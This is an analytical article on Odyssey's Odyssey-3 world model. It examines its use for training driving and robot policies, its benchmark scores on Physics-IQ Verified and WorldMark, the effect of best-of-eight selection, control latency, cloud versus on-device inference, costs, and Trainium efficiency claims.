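Imagined Autocurricula, another of these systems, starts the agent on short generated episodes and moves it on to longer and harder ones. This order suits world models because drift makes long episodes less trustworthy. The agent could then handle game levels it had never seen, although it had learned only from recordings and had never played the real game.

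Odyssey's own addition is the shared simulation of Agora-1, and driving needs something similar. In a simulator where one policy drives and the model generates the other drivers, those drivers behave like the average driver in the recordings. If each car had its own policy, two cars could learn that one should pull in on a narrow street to let the other pass. They could also develop habits that no human driver has, so developers would still need recordings of real traffic.

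An agent trained in a generated environment to learn something useful elsewhere, such as how to plan several steps ahead, will instead learn to exploit the simulator's flaws if it can. 송 reported that Cameron expects the world-model equivalent of reasoning within six months. If that means trying out actions in the model before choosing one, the same weakness would appear, because some of the futures that look best in the model would be impossible in reality.

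### Other learned driving simulators

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a far larger simulation programme than Odyssey. In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026), a generative simulator that produces both camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Engineers can alter a scene by writing a text prompt or by changing the layout or driving inputs.

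Waymo's world model is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). This lets it produce scenes that Waymo's cars have rarely or never met, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo says most other developers train their simulators from scratch on their own road data. Odyssey, like Waymo, is betting that general video teaches a model things about the world that driving recordings leave out. The main difference is that Waymo uses its simulator to extend a system that already drives, adding billions of simulated miles to its real ones, whereas Odyssey's 77% is for policies that learned entirely in simulation.

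Wayve, where Hawke used to work, has been developing a series of generative driving models called GAIA since 2023. Developers can also use a simulator only for testing, which is less demanding than training. A simulator that makes every policy look 20% better than it is will still rank them correctly, but a policy that trains in it for a million drives can learn to exploit the errors that inflate its score.

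In another project, according to kashyap7x, the developers first trained a policy to imitate a large number of expert demonstrations. They also reconstructed real scenes in 3D from driving logs. A separate model then generated dangerous behaviour, such as other cars cutting in, and the developers used reinforcement learning to train the policy on these situations. The finished policy drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without manual intervention, in conditions that included roadworks, rain and pedestrians hidden from view.

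Reconstructing the streets and generating only the behaviour of the other cars avoids some of the weaknesses of each method. The streets look real because they come from recordings, though they become unreliable far from the recorded path. Generating only the other cars' behaviour leaves fewer opportunities for objects to melt or vanish. The policy drove 200 kilometres without an intervention, but its true rate could still be one every 54 kilometres. Judging whether it did better than Odyssey's policy would require knowing how far Odyssey's cars drove.

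### One network or separate modules

Odyssey's driving work is also part of an older dispute about how to build a self-driving car. In the traditional design, a perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path. An *end-to-end* system uses a single network trained to turn sensor data into control commands.

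Song reported that Cameron objects to the hand-written rules in the traditional design and described the resulting cars as very robotic but not very intelligent. No set of rules covers everything that can happen on a street.

Splitting the system into modules can also lose information, because each module receives only what the previous one outputs. If perception outputs "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, standing still", the planner can't take into account that the pedestrian is a child watching a ball roll into the road. If perception outputs "unknown object", a cautious rule may stop the car for a plastic bag. An end-to-end network can use anything in the image that helps it drive, and a base model that has learned to predict how balls and children move should make those clues easier to use.

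Hawke also makes a more general case, telling an audience in June that end-to-end learning "almost always wins", according to Air Street Press. He added that few people agreed in 2018, but the approach is now the default in both self-driving and language models. This is a good argument about the direction of the field, but it is not evidence of how safe a particular car is.

Engineers who prefer separate modules value being able to check each one. If a car with separate modules hits a cyclist at night, its logs may show that the perception module detected the cyclist only 0.4 seconds before the crash. The engineers then know which module to fix, and they can test the new version on thousands of recorded cyclists before it goes back on the road. With a single network, they know the inputs and outputs, but the reason for the outputs is spread over millions or billions of parameters.

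A good world model would help engineers explain the crash. They could recreate it, give the cyclist a brighter jacket or a working lamp, and see whether the policy brakes in time. But the explanation would only be as reliable as the simulator. A policy trained in that same simulator may also drive well there because it shares the simulator's mistakes, so an independent simulator would be a better test.

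The two designs can also be combined. A car moving at 10 metres a second needs about 10.3 metres to stop if its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it at 6 metres per second squared. A small, separate program could apply the brakes whenever lidar detects something solid in the car's path within that distance. The program wouldn't have to identify the object, and engineers could test it thoroughly. It would sometimes brake for a plastic bag, which is the behaviour Cameron complains about, but it would only have to act when the main network had failed.

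The other reply to Cameron is that the existing industry's cars carry passengers without a driver. Waymo put its total at nearly 200 million driverless miles in February, while Odyssey's car in India had a safety driver. That mileage shows how much evidence a newcomer would have to collect, but it isn't clear evidence that modular systems are better, because Waymo's cars also rely heavily on learned networks.

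Even 200 million miles without a death would be weak evidence that a driverless car prevents deaths. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have 2.4 deaths over that distance, and they would have a 9% chance of having none. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, discussed this and other problems in the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026). Remote operators may help the cars out of difficulties, miles driven without passengers make injuries less likely, and results from one city may not hold in another. Developers also keep changing the software. This matters especially for a policy built on a base model, because when Odyssey replaces the base model, the car's behaviour can change everywhere at once, and the miles driven with the old model become much weaker evidence.

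## How accurately it predicts physical events

Robots and driving policies trained on Odyssey-3 depend on accurate predictions from the model. Odyssey's main evidence of accuracy is Odyssey-3 Pro's score of 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, a test in which a model sees the start of a real physics experiment and generates the rest. Popa wrote that, according to Odyssey, this is the highest score reported on the test's video-to-video leaderboard.

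A physics score means little without the details of the test. Odyssey-2 Max scored 58.52 on the physics part of VBench 2 and 93.02 on the physics part of another benchmark, according to Cameron.

### Sixty-six filmed experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduced the original benchmark, Physics-IQ, which has 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism. In one, a tennis ball rolls into a rubber duck, and in another, a teapot turns in front of a mirror.

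The researchers filmed each experiment from three angles, then repeated the experiments and filmed them again, producing 396 eight-second videos. The 198 videos from the first round are the test. A model gets a text description and the first three seconds of a video, and generates the remaining five. The second round shows how much the same experiment varies from one run to the next.

The test has two main versions. In the video-to-video version, which Odyssey entered, the model receives moving footage. In the image-to-video version, it receives only the frame at the three-second mark, and a still picture of a ball in mid-air doesn't show which way it is moving. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

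### How the scoring works

A program first compares neighbouring frames and marks the places where something changed. It does this for the real video and the generated one, then measures how well the marked areas A and B overlap, using *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = area in both A and B ÷ area in A or B

If each video has movement in 100 squares of a grid and 60 of those squares are the same, the IoU is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. The benchmark uses three versions of this measure and one of pixel colours:

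- Spatial IoU compares where things moved.
- Spatiotemporal IoU compares where and when they moved.
- Weighted spatial IoU compares where and how much they moved.
- Mean squared error (MSE) compares the colours of the pixels, and lower is better.

A ball that follows the right path half a second late does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Physics-IQ Verified then combines the four into a score for each task n:

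sₙ = ¼ [ min(1, r_MSE ÷ v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_M ÷ r_M) ]

Here v is the value for the generated video, r is the value for the second real take, and the sum runs over the three kinds of IoU. Both compare a video with the first real take. The final score is the average of sₙ over the 198 tasks, multiplied by 100. With some invented numbers:

| Measure | Generated video (v) | Second real take (r) | Ratio |
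|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial IoU | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Spatiotemporal IoU | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weighted spatial IoU | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| MSE | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

The four ratios average 0.475, so this task would score 47.5. A score of 100 would mean that the model matched the recording as closely as a repeat of the experiment does. Odyssey could have scored 66.1 by coming close on every experiment, or by getting some nearly perfect and others badly wrong, so the score isn't the share of experiments it got right.

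### What "Verified" changed

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the original benchmark and corrected three kinds of problem. The company Anates Labs led the work, and two Google DeepMind researchers who had helped create the original advised.

The first problem was that 69 of the text descriptions were unclear. One described a rubber duck sitting still on a table, and the video model Wan 2.2 added a hand that played with the duck. The new description specifies that the scene contains nothing else. Another left out how fast the tennis ball was rolling. Rädsch and colleagues wanted each description to include enough information for a person to predict the result, without giving the result away.

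They also found irrelevant movement in 59 of the recordings, such as a turning piece of apparatus, and removed it from the comparison.

The third change was to the formula. The original was

S = ⅓ Σ_M ( Σₙ v_M,n ÷ Σₙ r_M,n ) − (1/N) Σₙ ( v_MSE,n − r_MSE,n )

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. Because it added up all N tasks before dividing, some experiments counted more than others, and nobody could trace a poor score to a particular experiment. It also made the colour error almost irrelevant. Applied to the single task in the table, the old formula gives 0.500 − 0.006, or 49.4 points. Halving the colour error would add half a point to that, but ten points under the new formula.

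The corrections changed the ranking of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested, and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Better descriptions alone raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 12.7 to 25.3 under the original formula, largely because the model stopped moving the camera. Some apparent physics errors had therefore come from a misunderstanding about how to film the scene.

### How other models score

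The published scores below are all for the image-to-video test.

| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 | Its developers |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 | Leaderboard, 16 September 2026 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 36.2 | Leaderboard, 16 September 2026 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 | Rädsch and colleagues |
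| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.1 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| P-Video | 25.3 | Rädsch and colleagues |

The top three come from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), which compares 17 models. Popa listed models from Nvidia and Black Forest Labs among Odyssey-3 Pro's competitors on the video-to-video test but did not give their scores, so the size of Odyssey's lead is unclear.

All six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested were much better at predicting where things move than when. Grok Imagine Video, for example, scored 52.7 on spatial IoU but 21.4 on spatiotemporal IoU. This is a serious weakness for robotics, since a gripper that closes in the right place half a second late misses a moving object. Odyssey's timing score would be more informative than its total, but none of the launch reports broke the total down.

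A model behind an online service can also change without notice, so its leaderboard rank is reliable only for the date it was tested. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 and averaged 15.7 in April 2026.

### The best of eight attempts

Odyssey's 66.1 uses the best of eight attempts at each task, Popa reported. A video model generates a different continuation every time, and some are closer to the recording than others. If the scores of the attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of eight averages

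μ + 1.42σ

With a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 4, that is about 65.7. A model that typically scores 60 could therefore have a reported score of nearly 66 without predicting any better.

The real effect may be larger than in this example, because Odyssey picked the best attempt for each task separately. Rädsch and colleagues ran the entire benchmark four times for each model. For four of the six models, the total had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 0.8 points. Scores on single tasks vary more, because good and bad luck on 198 tasks largely cancels out in the total. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation on a single task is √198 (about 14) times as large, or 8 to 11 points. Picking the best of eight complete runs would then add about one point to the total, while picking the best of eight attempts at each task would add 12 to 16.

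On that estimate, Odyssey-3 Pro's average attempt would score between 50 and 54. This is probably too low, because a model's attempts should differ less when it is given three seconds of movement, which leaves fewer possible outcomes than a single frame. With a standard deviation of 4, the average would be 60.4. If Odyssey chose the attempts by their scores, an average in the fifties seems most likely.

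Odyssey may have chosen its attempts in another way, and Popa does not say. A fairer method is to have a program choose without seeing the real outcome. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, had a video model called MAGI-1 make 16 attempts at each task in the original Physics-IQ, and picked the one whose frames changed most smoothly. This raised the score from 50.01 to 64.50 with no change to the video model. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether anything in each video breaks the laws of physics. If Odyssey selected its attempts like this, 66.1 is a fair score for the model and a judge together, though they need eight times as much computation as the model alone.

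Leaderboard entries do not all follow the same procedure. Rädsch and colleagues averaged complete runs without any selection, and they note that Nvidia's official image-to-video entry used a different method of writing descriptions. When they wrote, the best score on the original benchmark, 62.6, came from a system that chose among several attempts. None of the launch coverage reports whether Odyssey's video-to-video rivals also had eight attempts. Odyssey could largely settle the question by publishing the average of its eight attempts, which would require no new experiments.

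### Why a robot can't choose afterwards

Suppose a robot is about to push a full cup, and its model generates eight futures. The cup tips over in three and stays upright in five. After the push, at least one of the eight will probably look like an excellent prediction, but the robot had to choose how hard to push before there was any way to tell which one.

The robot could still use all eight futures by treating them as a 3 in 8 chance of a spill and pushing more gently. That works only if the model generates each outcome about as often as it happens in reality. A model that always generated the most likely outcome would never show a spill that happens a third of the time. Odyssey's *Introducing CaliBench* makes the same argument about simulators, which must reproduce the full range of plausible futures if developers are to test cars and robots in them. No model was best in every CaliBench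 scene. Reducing guidance towards the prompt produced more varied futures but also more videos that were too garbled to score.

Best-of-eight scoring can reward variety so much that a weaker predictor scores higher. For example, a model that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 2 is a better predictor on any single attempt than one that averages 56 with a standard deviation of 6. With eight attempts each, however, the first would score 62.8 and the second 64.5.

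### WorldMark

Odyssey also tested Odyssey-3 on *WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for worlds that a user can move through. The benchmark gives each model a starting picture and a sequence of commands to move forward, back, left or right, or to turn left or right. The easiest sequences have one command and last 20 seconds, while the hardest have three, last a minute and may take the user away from a place and back again. Models accept commands in different formats, so a small program translates the same sequence for each one.

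The benchmark has 50 scenes. Half are realistic and half are stylised, for example to look like an oil painting or Minecraft. Each scene has a first-person version and a third-person version with a visible character. This gives four categories, each with 125 videos per model.

Xu and colleagues score the videos on nine measures. Four are about control:

- Does the view move in the direction of the command?
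- Does it move only in that direction, without drifting?
- How quickly does it respond to a new command?
- Does it keep moving steadily until the command ends?

Three more are about memory. They measure whether the picture stays stable from one moment to the next, whether the scene fits together as a 3D space, and whether a place looks the same when the user returns. The last two cover image quality.

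Odyssey-3 came first in three of the four categories, according to Odyssey's own evaluation. 杨 reported its scores in those three, and Darth Sahara reported that it finished behind Lyra 2.0 and AlayaWorld in the fourth. Xu and colleagues' result tables have no overall score, so the rival scores below are unweighted averages of the nine measures in those tables. Odyssey may have weighted the measures differently.

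| Category | Odyssey-3 | Best rival in the WorldMark paper |
|---|---|---|
| First-person, realistic | Third | Lyra 2.0, 83.0 |
| First-person, stylised | 77.2 | AlayaWorld, 77.2 |
| Third-person, realistic | 79.0 | HY-World 1.5, 76.3 |
| Third-person, stylised | 76.3 | HY-World 1.5, 74.4 |

By this calculation, the win in first-person stylised scenes becomes a tie. The third-person wins are clearer, but that comparison included only the five of the paper's ten models that can show a character from behind, which excluded Lyra 2.0 and AlayaWorld.

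The category Odyssey-3 did not win, first-person realistic scenes, is the closest to what the camera on a car or drone sees. A robot arm's cameras, by contrast, may not move at all, and controlling the arm requires predicting what happens to the objects it touches. WorldMark deliberately leaves out the movement of objects because it is hard to separate from the movement of the camera, so a model could get a perfect score even if it predicted that a dropped plate would float.

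### Do better predictions make better policies?

Odyssey-3 could predict the world well and still be a poor basis for controlling machines.

Physics-IQ only requires a model to continue a scene that has already begun, with no actions involved. A robot has to compare the results of different actions, but a model that ignored the robot's commands could still do well on the benchmark. The scoring is also based on areas of the picture, so a large moving shadow affects the score more than a two-millimetre gap between a plug and its socket.

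Image quality is an even worse guide to how well a model follows movement commands. Among the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested in first-person realistic scenes, those with better-looking images tended to respond more slowly to these commands, with a correlation of −0.82. Yume 1.5 had the best-looking images but ranked last at moving in the right direction.

Some tests use robot scenes. *WorldPhy* (2026) scores 13 world models on whether a generated robot follows its instructions and on six aspects of physical plausibility. The models that followed instructions better did not always score better overall. For example, a video could end with the cup in the right place even though the gripper had passed through it. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) uses Physics-IQ Verified alongside EWMBench, which compares a generated robot's movements with those of a real one. Both robot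 tests are more relevant to controlling robots, but they grade generated videos rather than how well a real robot performs.

Nvidia's Cosmos 3 allows a rough comparison between physics prediction and robot control. Nvidia reported that the Cosmos 3 family, whose policy topped the RoboArena ranking, also had the best open image-to-video model in another ranking, which fits Odyssey's argument. But Cosmos3-Nano came only fourth of six in Rädsch and colleagues' physics test, and a policy built on it was still among the best on the RoboLab tasks. A mediocre physics score evidently doesn't prevent good control. It's hard to conclude much more from one family of models, especially since its policies also learned from recorded robot actions.

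*StrucPhysVideo* is similarly limited as evidence. It adapts its physics model to predict what a robot's commands will do, and tests the result on 5,000 clips. The generated gripper followed the recorded path more closely than a rival model's did, scoring 0.833 against 0.791. The paper leaves the use of such predictions in actual robot policies to future work.

Training the same decoder on five base models with different physics scores would directly test whether better physics helps. If the models ranked in the same order by success rate as by physics score, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since five models can be ranked in 120 ways. Odyssey could start with its standard and Pro versions. If Pro's better physics helps, a robot arm should spill less cereal when it runs on Pro than when it runs on the standard version.

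Physical accuracy should be more closely linked to results when the model serves as a simulator. But Odyssey has not published physics scores for the simulator that produced the 77% driving result, so how much of the 23% shortfall came from bad physics is unknown.

### Physical laws or similar footage

Researchers disagree about whether good predictions show that a video model understands physics. Motamed and colleagues write that video models may discover the laws of physics, or they may be sophisticated pixel predictors whose output looks realistic without that understanding.

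Cameron takes the first position, arguing that without learned physics a long rollout would soon become incoherent. There is good reason to think this is at least partly right, because no model can store every way a glass might fall, and a general rule takes far less space than millions of examples.

The opposing view is that the model blends footage of similar events. A ball rolling down a ramp looks much like thousands of other balls on ramps, so a model can predict its motion well without having learned anything resembling Newton's laws. If so, accuracy should fall quickly when a situation is unlike anything in the training data.

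Later results cast doubt on whether only a model with a deep understanding of physics can solve Physics-IQ, as Motamed and colleagues intended. In the StrucPhysVideo work, an existing model's score rose from 37.9 to 45.5 after training on 20,000 hours of video, half of it chosen to show physical processes. Laboratory demonstrations were one of the categories used to label the videos. The model may have learned more physics, or it may have seen more footage that looks like the test.

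The results of Internò and colleagues are harder to reconcile with Motamed's claim. Their method uses networks trained only on still images, with no training in physics, and detects jumps and sharp turns in how these networks represent successive frames. Given pairs of videos in which one breaks a physical law, it identified the physically correct video 98.3% of the time on one benchmark and 93.3% on another. The researchers explicitly do not claim that the networks understand physics. Yet the same method added more than 14 points to a Physics-IQ score, so the benchmark must in good part reward smooth, ordinary-looking motion.

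Better evidence would come from cases where physical law predicts a different outcome from the one in familiar footage. 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026) introduced a new test of physical laws with the example of a floating block of ice with a stone frozen inside. When plain ice melts in a glass, the water level stays the same. With a stone inside, the level falls, because the stone was held up by the ice and now rests on the bottom. Videos of plain ice are far more common, so a model that blends footage would probably show the level staying the same. The best model in that test scored only 57.

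Another option is to measure whether a generated video obeys a physical law, instead of how closely it resembles a recording. Rädsch and colleagues describe a benchmark called Morpheus that checks whether quantities that should stay constant, such as energy, do so. It works for a swinging pendulum but not for a splash, where there is no single object to follow.

A model that only blends similar footage could be accurate enough for most of what a household robot does, because cups, plates and doors appear in so much video. This limitation matters more on the road, where dangerous moments are rare, and in Cameron's plan for a model that can operate unfamiliar hardware with no examples. A robot with an unusual body will move in ways that nobody has filmed, so such a model would have no similar footage to blend.

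## Running the model on a moving machine

Physics-IQ sets no time limit, but a machine keeps moving while the model computes, so the image the model used to choose its instructions is out of date by the time the motors respond.

### From camera to motor

A control cycle begins when the camera takes a picture. The machine sends the picture to the computer running the model, the model works out an action, the computer sends the command back, and a motor starts to act on it. The table divides a delay of 200 milliseconds between these stages for a car driving at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second). The times are invented but plausible for a car that relies on a data centre.

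| Stage | Time | Distance the car travels |
|---|---|---|
| Capture: the camera records and reads out the picture | 25 ms | 0.35 m |
| Transmission: the car compresses the picture and sends it | 30 ms | 0.42 m |
| Inference: the model computes an action | 100 ms | 1.39 m |
| Return: the command travels back | 20 ms | 0.28 m |
| Actuation: the steering motor begins to turn | 25 ms | 0.35 m |
| Total | 200 ms | 2.78 m |

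A pedestrian who steps out just after the camera has taken a picture won't appear until the next one. At ten pictures a second, that can add another 100 milliseconds of delay, or 1.4 metres of travel.

Running the model in the car would remove most of the transmission and return time, during which the car travels about 70 centimetres in this example. But inference takes longer than any other stage, and a car has limited room for computing hardware. If the car's chip needed 160 milliseconds for inference instead of 100, the car would react later than it did with the data centre.

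Occasional long delays can matter more than the average delay. If a robot sends five requests a second and one reply in 1,000 arrives a full second late, the robot gets 18 late replies an hour.

None of the press accounts of Odyssey-3 gives a response time for a robot, a car or a drone. The nearest published figure is for Odyssey's 2025 video model. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI startup Odyssey demos interactive AI generated video*, that model had a latency of 40 milliseconds under ideal conditions when it ran on clusters of Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and Europe. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 56 centimetres in that time. The older model only had to update a picture on a screen, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast Odyssey-3 can steer.

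### Planning ahead and correcting locally

Predicting several actions at once, in a chunk, reduces waiting because the machine can carry out one chunk while the computer prepares the next. The computer only has to finish each chunk before the previous one runs out.

The drawback is that the machine acts on older information. Suppose a chunk covers 2.1 seconds, as in Nvidia's policy for the DROID arm, and takes 1.5 seconds to compute. The first action then relies on a picture that is 1.5 seconds old, and the last on one that is about 3.6 seconds old. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, so a driving policy needs much faster inference or much shorter chunks.

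The model must also plan from where the machine will be when the chunk starts, not from where it was in the picture. World models should be good at this prediction. A car's own movement over 200 milliseconds is easy to predict, but if a pedestrian changes direction during that time, the model has no picture of it yet.

A simple, fast controller on the machine can handle corrections that don't require understanding the scene. The model might send a position for the gripper 15 times a second, while the controller compares the joint positions with the planned path 1,000 times a second and adjusts the motors. If a carton is heavier than expected and the arm sags, the controller adds power within milliseconds. But it won't stop for a hand in the way, because it doesn't use the camera.

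*TWIRL #23* (Carr, 2026) describes general-purpose robots as several models stitched together, each running at its own speed. The top layer is a reasoning model, which can respond slowly to a request for a sandwich. The layers below it are a VLA policy, then a faster policy that links vision to movement, then reflexes. Only the slower layers can tolerate some delay. Carr writes that the two fastest layers barely exist yet, and that throwing a baseball at such a robot would damage it.

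The delay also depends on how much the model generates. arxiviq's *FLEX-π* summarises work on a world-action model that can produce actions alone in about 60 milliseconds, or run its full joint generation in about 193. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 0.8 metres in the shorter time and 2.7 metres in the longer. Odyssey-3's response time will depend on whether it has to generate video before each movement.

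### Cameron's case for the cloud

Cameron expects the AI that controls robots to run in data centres and reach the machines over connections such as Starlink, the satellite internet service, 송 reported. He doubts that open-weight world models running on the machines themselves will become the norm. He thinks a system confined to local hardware is always at a disadvantage.

Factories need speed and reliability, but he says they can connect their robots by Ethernet and Wi-Fi. He says robots in homes can move slowly, which makes up for the poorer connections they may have.

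The answer for factories is convincing, at least for a wired connection inside the building. A factory could put the server on site, which would avoid the internet but lose some of the cloud's flexibility.

For home robots, moving slowly is a weaker answer to delay. It limits the harm a robot can do by bumping into something, but the people and objects around it still move at their normal speed. A glass that slips off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. Even if a robot carries a hot pan slowly, a child running nearby at three metres a second covers 60 centimetres during a 200-millisecond delay.

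Neither answer covers cars or drones, which can't rely on a cable and often can't move slowly. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for an average of 86 seconds a day. That hardly matters for a robot emptying a dishwasher, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.2 kilometres in 86 seconds.

Privacy is another reason to keep control in the home, since a household robot's cameras will capture children, visitors and letters on the table. But running the model locally doesn't guarantee privacy, because the manufacturer may still collect the recordings to improve the model. In 智东西's *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026), Sri Elaprolu, who directs a frontier AI science and engineering team at AWS, described how robots send operating data back to the cloud and developers use it to update their models.

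Elaprolu also disagrees with Cameron about where some of the control should run. He would use the cloud for training, tuning, simulation and any task that can wait for a reply. But he thinks real-time motion control and safety responses should run on the robot as far as possible, because a robot in danger can't wait for the cloud to reply. This advice is striking because it comes from Odyssey's preferred cloud provider, which would earn more if robots sent everything to a data centre.

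### Models small enough to carry

Developers already make robot policies that run on the robot itself. Nvidia's *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 and reports its speed on four of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots. Each time below is for a chunk of 32 actions.

| Board | Memory | Time per chunk | Fast enough for 15 actions a second? |
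|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 | 128 GB | 1.5 s | Yes |
| T4000 | 64 GB | 2.2 s | No, by about 3.5% |
| T3000 (emulated) | 32 GB | 2.6 s | No |
| T2000 | 16 GB | 5.2 s | No |

At five actions a second, a chunk lasts 6.4 seconds and all four boards keep up. "Real time" here means that the board computes movements at least as fast as the arm carries them out, not that the arm reacts immediately.

The largest board has more than enough memory for Odyssey-3, but it may not be fast enough. If computing time grew in proportion to parameter count, a 14-billion-parameter model would take about 5.3 seconds per chunk on the T5000. The estimate is rough because Nvidia's model generates video and actions together over four denoising steps, and Odyssey-3 may work differently.

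The RoboLab results give Cameron some support, since this small policy did much worse than Nvidia's larger one. But FLUX 3 Action, which is less than half the size of Nvidia's larger policy, beat them both. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, considers efficiency essential for running models locally and has tested the model on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 5090, and on data-centre chips. The company's published figures imply that the single-step version takes about 32 milliseconds per call on one of those data-centre chips, the B200.

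A robot could also split the work between models. Black Forest Labs combined fast action prediction with larger reasoning models that planned the task, and got up to 54% more successes per dollar. In a house, the planner could run in the cloud and the action model on the robot. If the connection dropped, the robot wouldn't get its next task, but it could still put down the plate it was holding.

송 reported that Cameron wants to use efficient serving to help train the next big model, which would then train a new generation of small ones. Waymo already does something similar in its cars, and its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes distilling a large foundation model into smaller student models.

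### Twenty cents to turn on a lamp

Cameron put the cost of one run of the lamp task at about 20 cents, according to both 송 and 羅. This pays for inference, not for the robot or its repairs. A robot that did 500 such tasks a day would cost

500 × $0.20 = $100 a day, or $36,500 a year.

Five hundred tasks a day would be a heavy workload, about one every three minutes around the clock. A household robot doing 50 tasks a day would cost $10 a day, still more than most families would pay for tasks like turning on lamps. If only 80% of attempts succeeded and failed attempts cost just as much, 500 completed tasks would cost $125 instead of $100.

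Nobody has reported how long the lamp task took, so the hourly price is unknown. The Decoder put the cost of Odyssey's 2025 video model at one to two dollars per user-hour. At that rate, 20 cents would buy 6 to 12 minutes. Plugging in a lamp probably took less time than that, so controlling the arms may well cost more per hour than streaming the older model.

Whether a local computer would be cheaper than the cloud depends on how much the robot works. Suppose a computer that could do the same job cost $5,000. Ignoring electricity, it would pay for itself in 50 days at 500 tasks a day, but would take almost seven years at ten tasks a day. Robots that work occasionally can share a data centre's chips instead of each carrying one that sits idle. The cloud may therefore suit homes better on cost than on reaction time, while a busy factory has good reason to buy its own hardware.

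Cameron expects the price to fall as serving becomes more efficient. Elaprolu worries that inference could become very expensive as fleets grow and more robots depend on one model. He suggests smaller models, or quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory and can run faster.

### What the Trainium figures measure

Odyssey's efficiency claims for Amazon's Trainium 3 chips are mostly about training. The basic measure is *model FLOP utilisation* (MFU), the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that goes into the calculations the model requires. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal points.)

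MFU = (operations the model needs ÷ time taken) ÷ (number of chips × maximum operations per second for each chip)

If a training step needs 800 trillion operations, and a chip that can do at most 100 trillion a second finishes it in ten seconds, the MFU is 80%. The other 20% of the chip's capacity is lost while it waits for data or does other work.

On an undated page about its chips, Amazon puts Odyssey's MFU on Trainium 3 at 80% and says that the industry considers 40 to 50% well optimised. At that rate, Odyssey would get 1.6 to 2 times as much useful work out of each chip as a good team normally does. Ron Diamant, who oversees the development of Trainium, said that Odyssey's engineers needed very little help from Amazon. He also said that the chips can sustain this load over long runs without overheating, a problem he thinks many competitors have.

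In December, Odyssey and AWS presented a figure of over 85%, but it covers only the most computationally demanding part of the work, so it may not be an improvement on the earlier 80%. For example, if that part took 80% of the time at 85% utilisation and the rest ran at 50%, overall utilisation would be 78%. 송 also calls the new figure an operating rate without defining the term, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

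The claim of 3.5 times better performance per dollar is harder to interpret, because 송's report doesn't say what Odyssey compared Trainium with. It may have been the Nvidia B200 chips on which Odyssey trained its previous model. Raising utilisation from 40% to 85% would then account for a factor of 2.1, leaving about 1.6 for price and everything else. But the comparison could also be with Odyssey's early, untuned attempts on Trainium. The figure would then measure how much the engineers improved their software, and would not be evidence that Trainium is better value than Nvidia's chips. Elaprolu makes the much more modest general claim that Trainium delivers 30 to 50% more effective performance than comparable hardware in some cases.

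Amazon has an interest in these figures looking good. It invested in Odyssey in June, as The Irish Times and Popa reported. It also supplies the chips, sells computing time on them and hosted the conference where the two companies presented the December figures. The figures may be right, but all the evidence for them comes from Amazon and Odyssey.

A model that trains efficiently can still be expensive or slow to run on a robot. In training, engineers can keep a chip busy with large batches of video, but a single robot sends one request at a time. A data centre can combine requests from many robots, but then the earliest request must wait for the others. The car in the earlier example would travel another 70 centimetres during a 50-millisecond wait.

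### When the model is wrong or the link fails

The press accounts of Odyssey's machines mention only one safeguard, the safety driver in India. Popa, 송 and 羅 don't report who could stop the arms, the humanoids or the drones, what the machines do if they lose their connection, or whether an independent system can override the model.

A lost connection is the easier problem. Engineers usually add a *watchdog*, a timer on the machine that starts a fallback if no valid command arrives in time. Choosing the fallback is difficult because each machine needs its own, even though one base model may be able to control them all. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, although it should keep hold of the plate. A humanoid needs power and active balance to stay standing, so cutting the motors would make it fall. A drone might hover and then land, but a car that stops suddenly in a fast lane creates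 a new danger.

Waabi, which develops self-driving vehicles, says its system has several layers of redundancy in hardware and software and defaults to "minimal-risk maneuvers" after a fault. This is the company's own description, but it states what the vehicle is supposed to do. For each machine it demonstrates, Odyssey could publish what the machine is supposed to do after a fault and how often that fallback has worked in tests.

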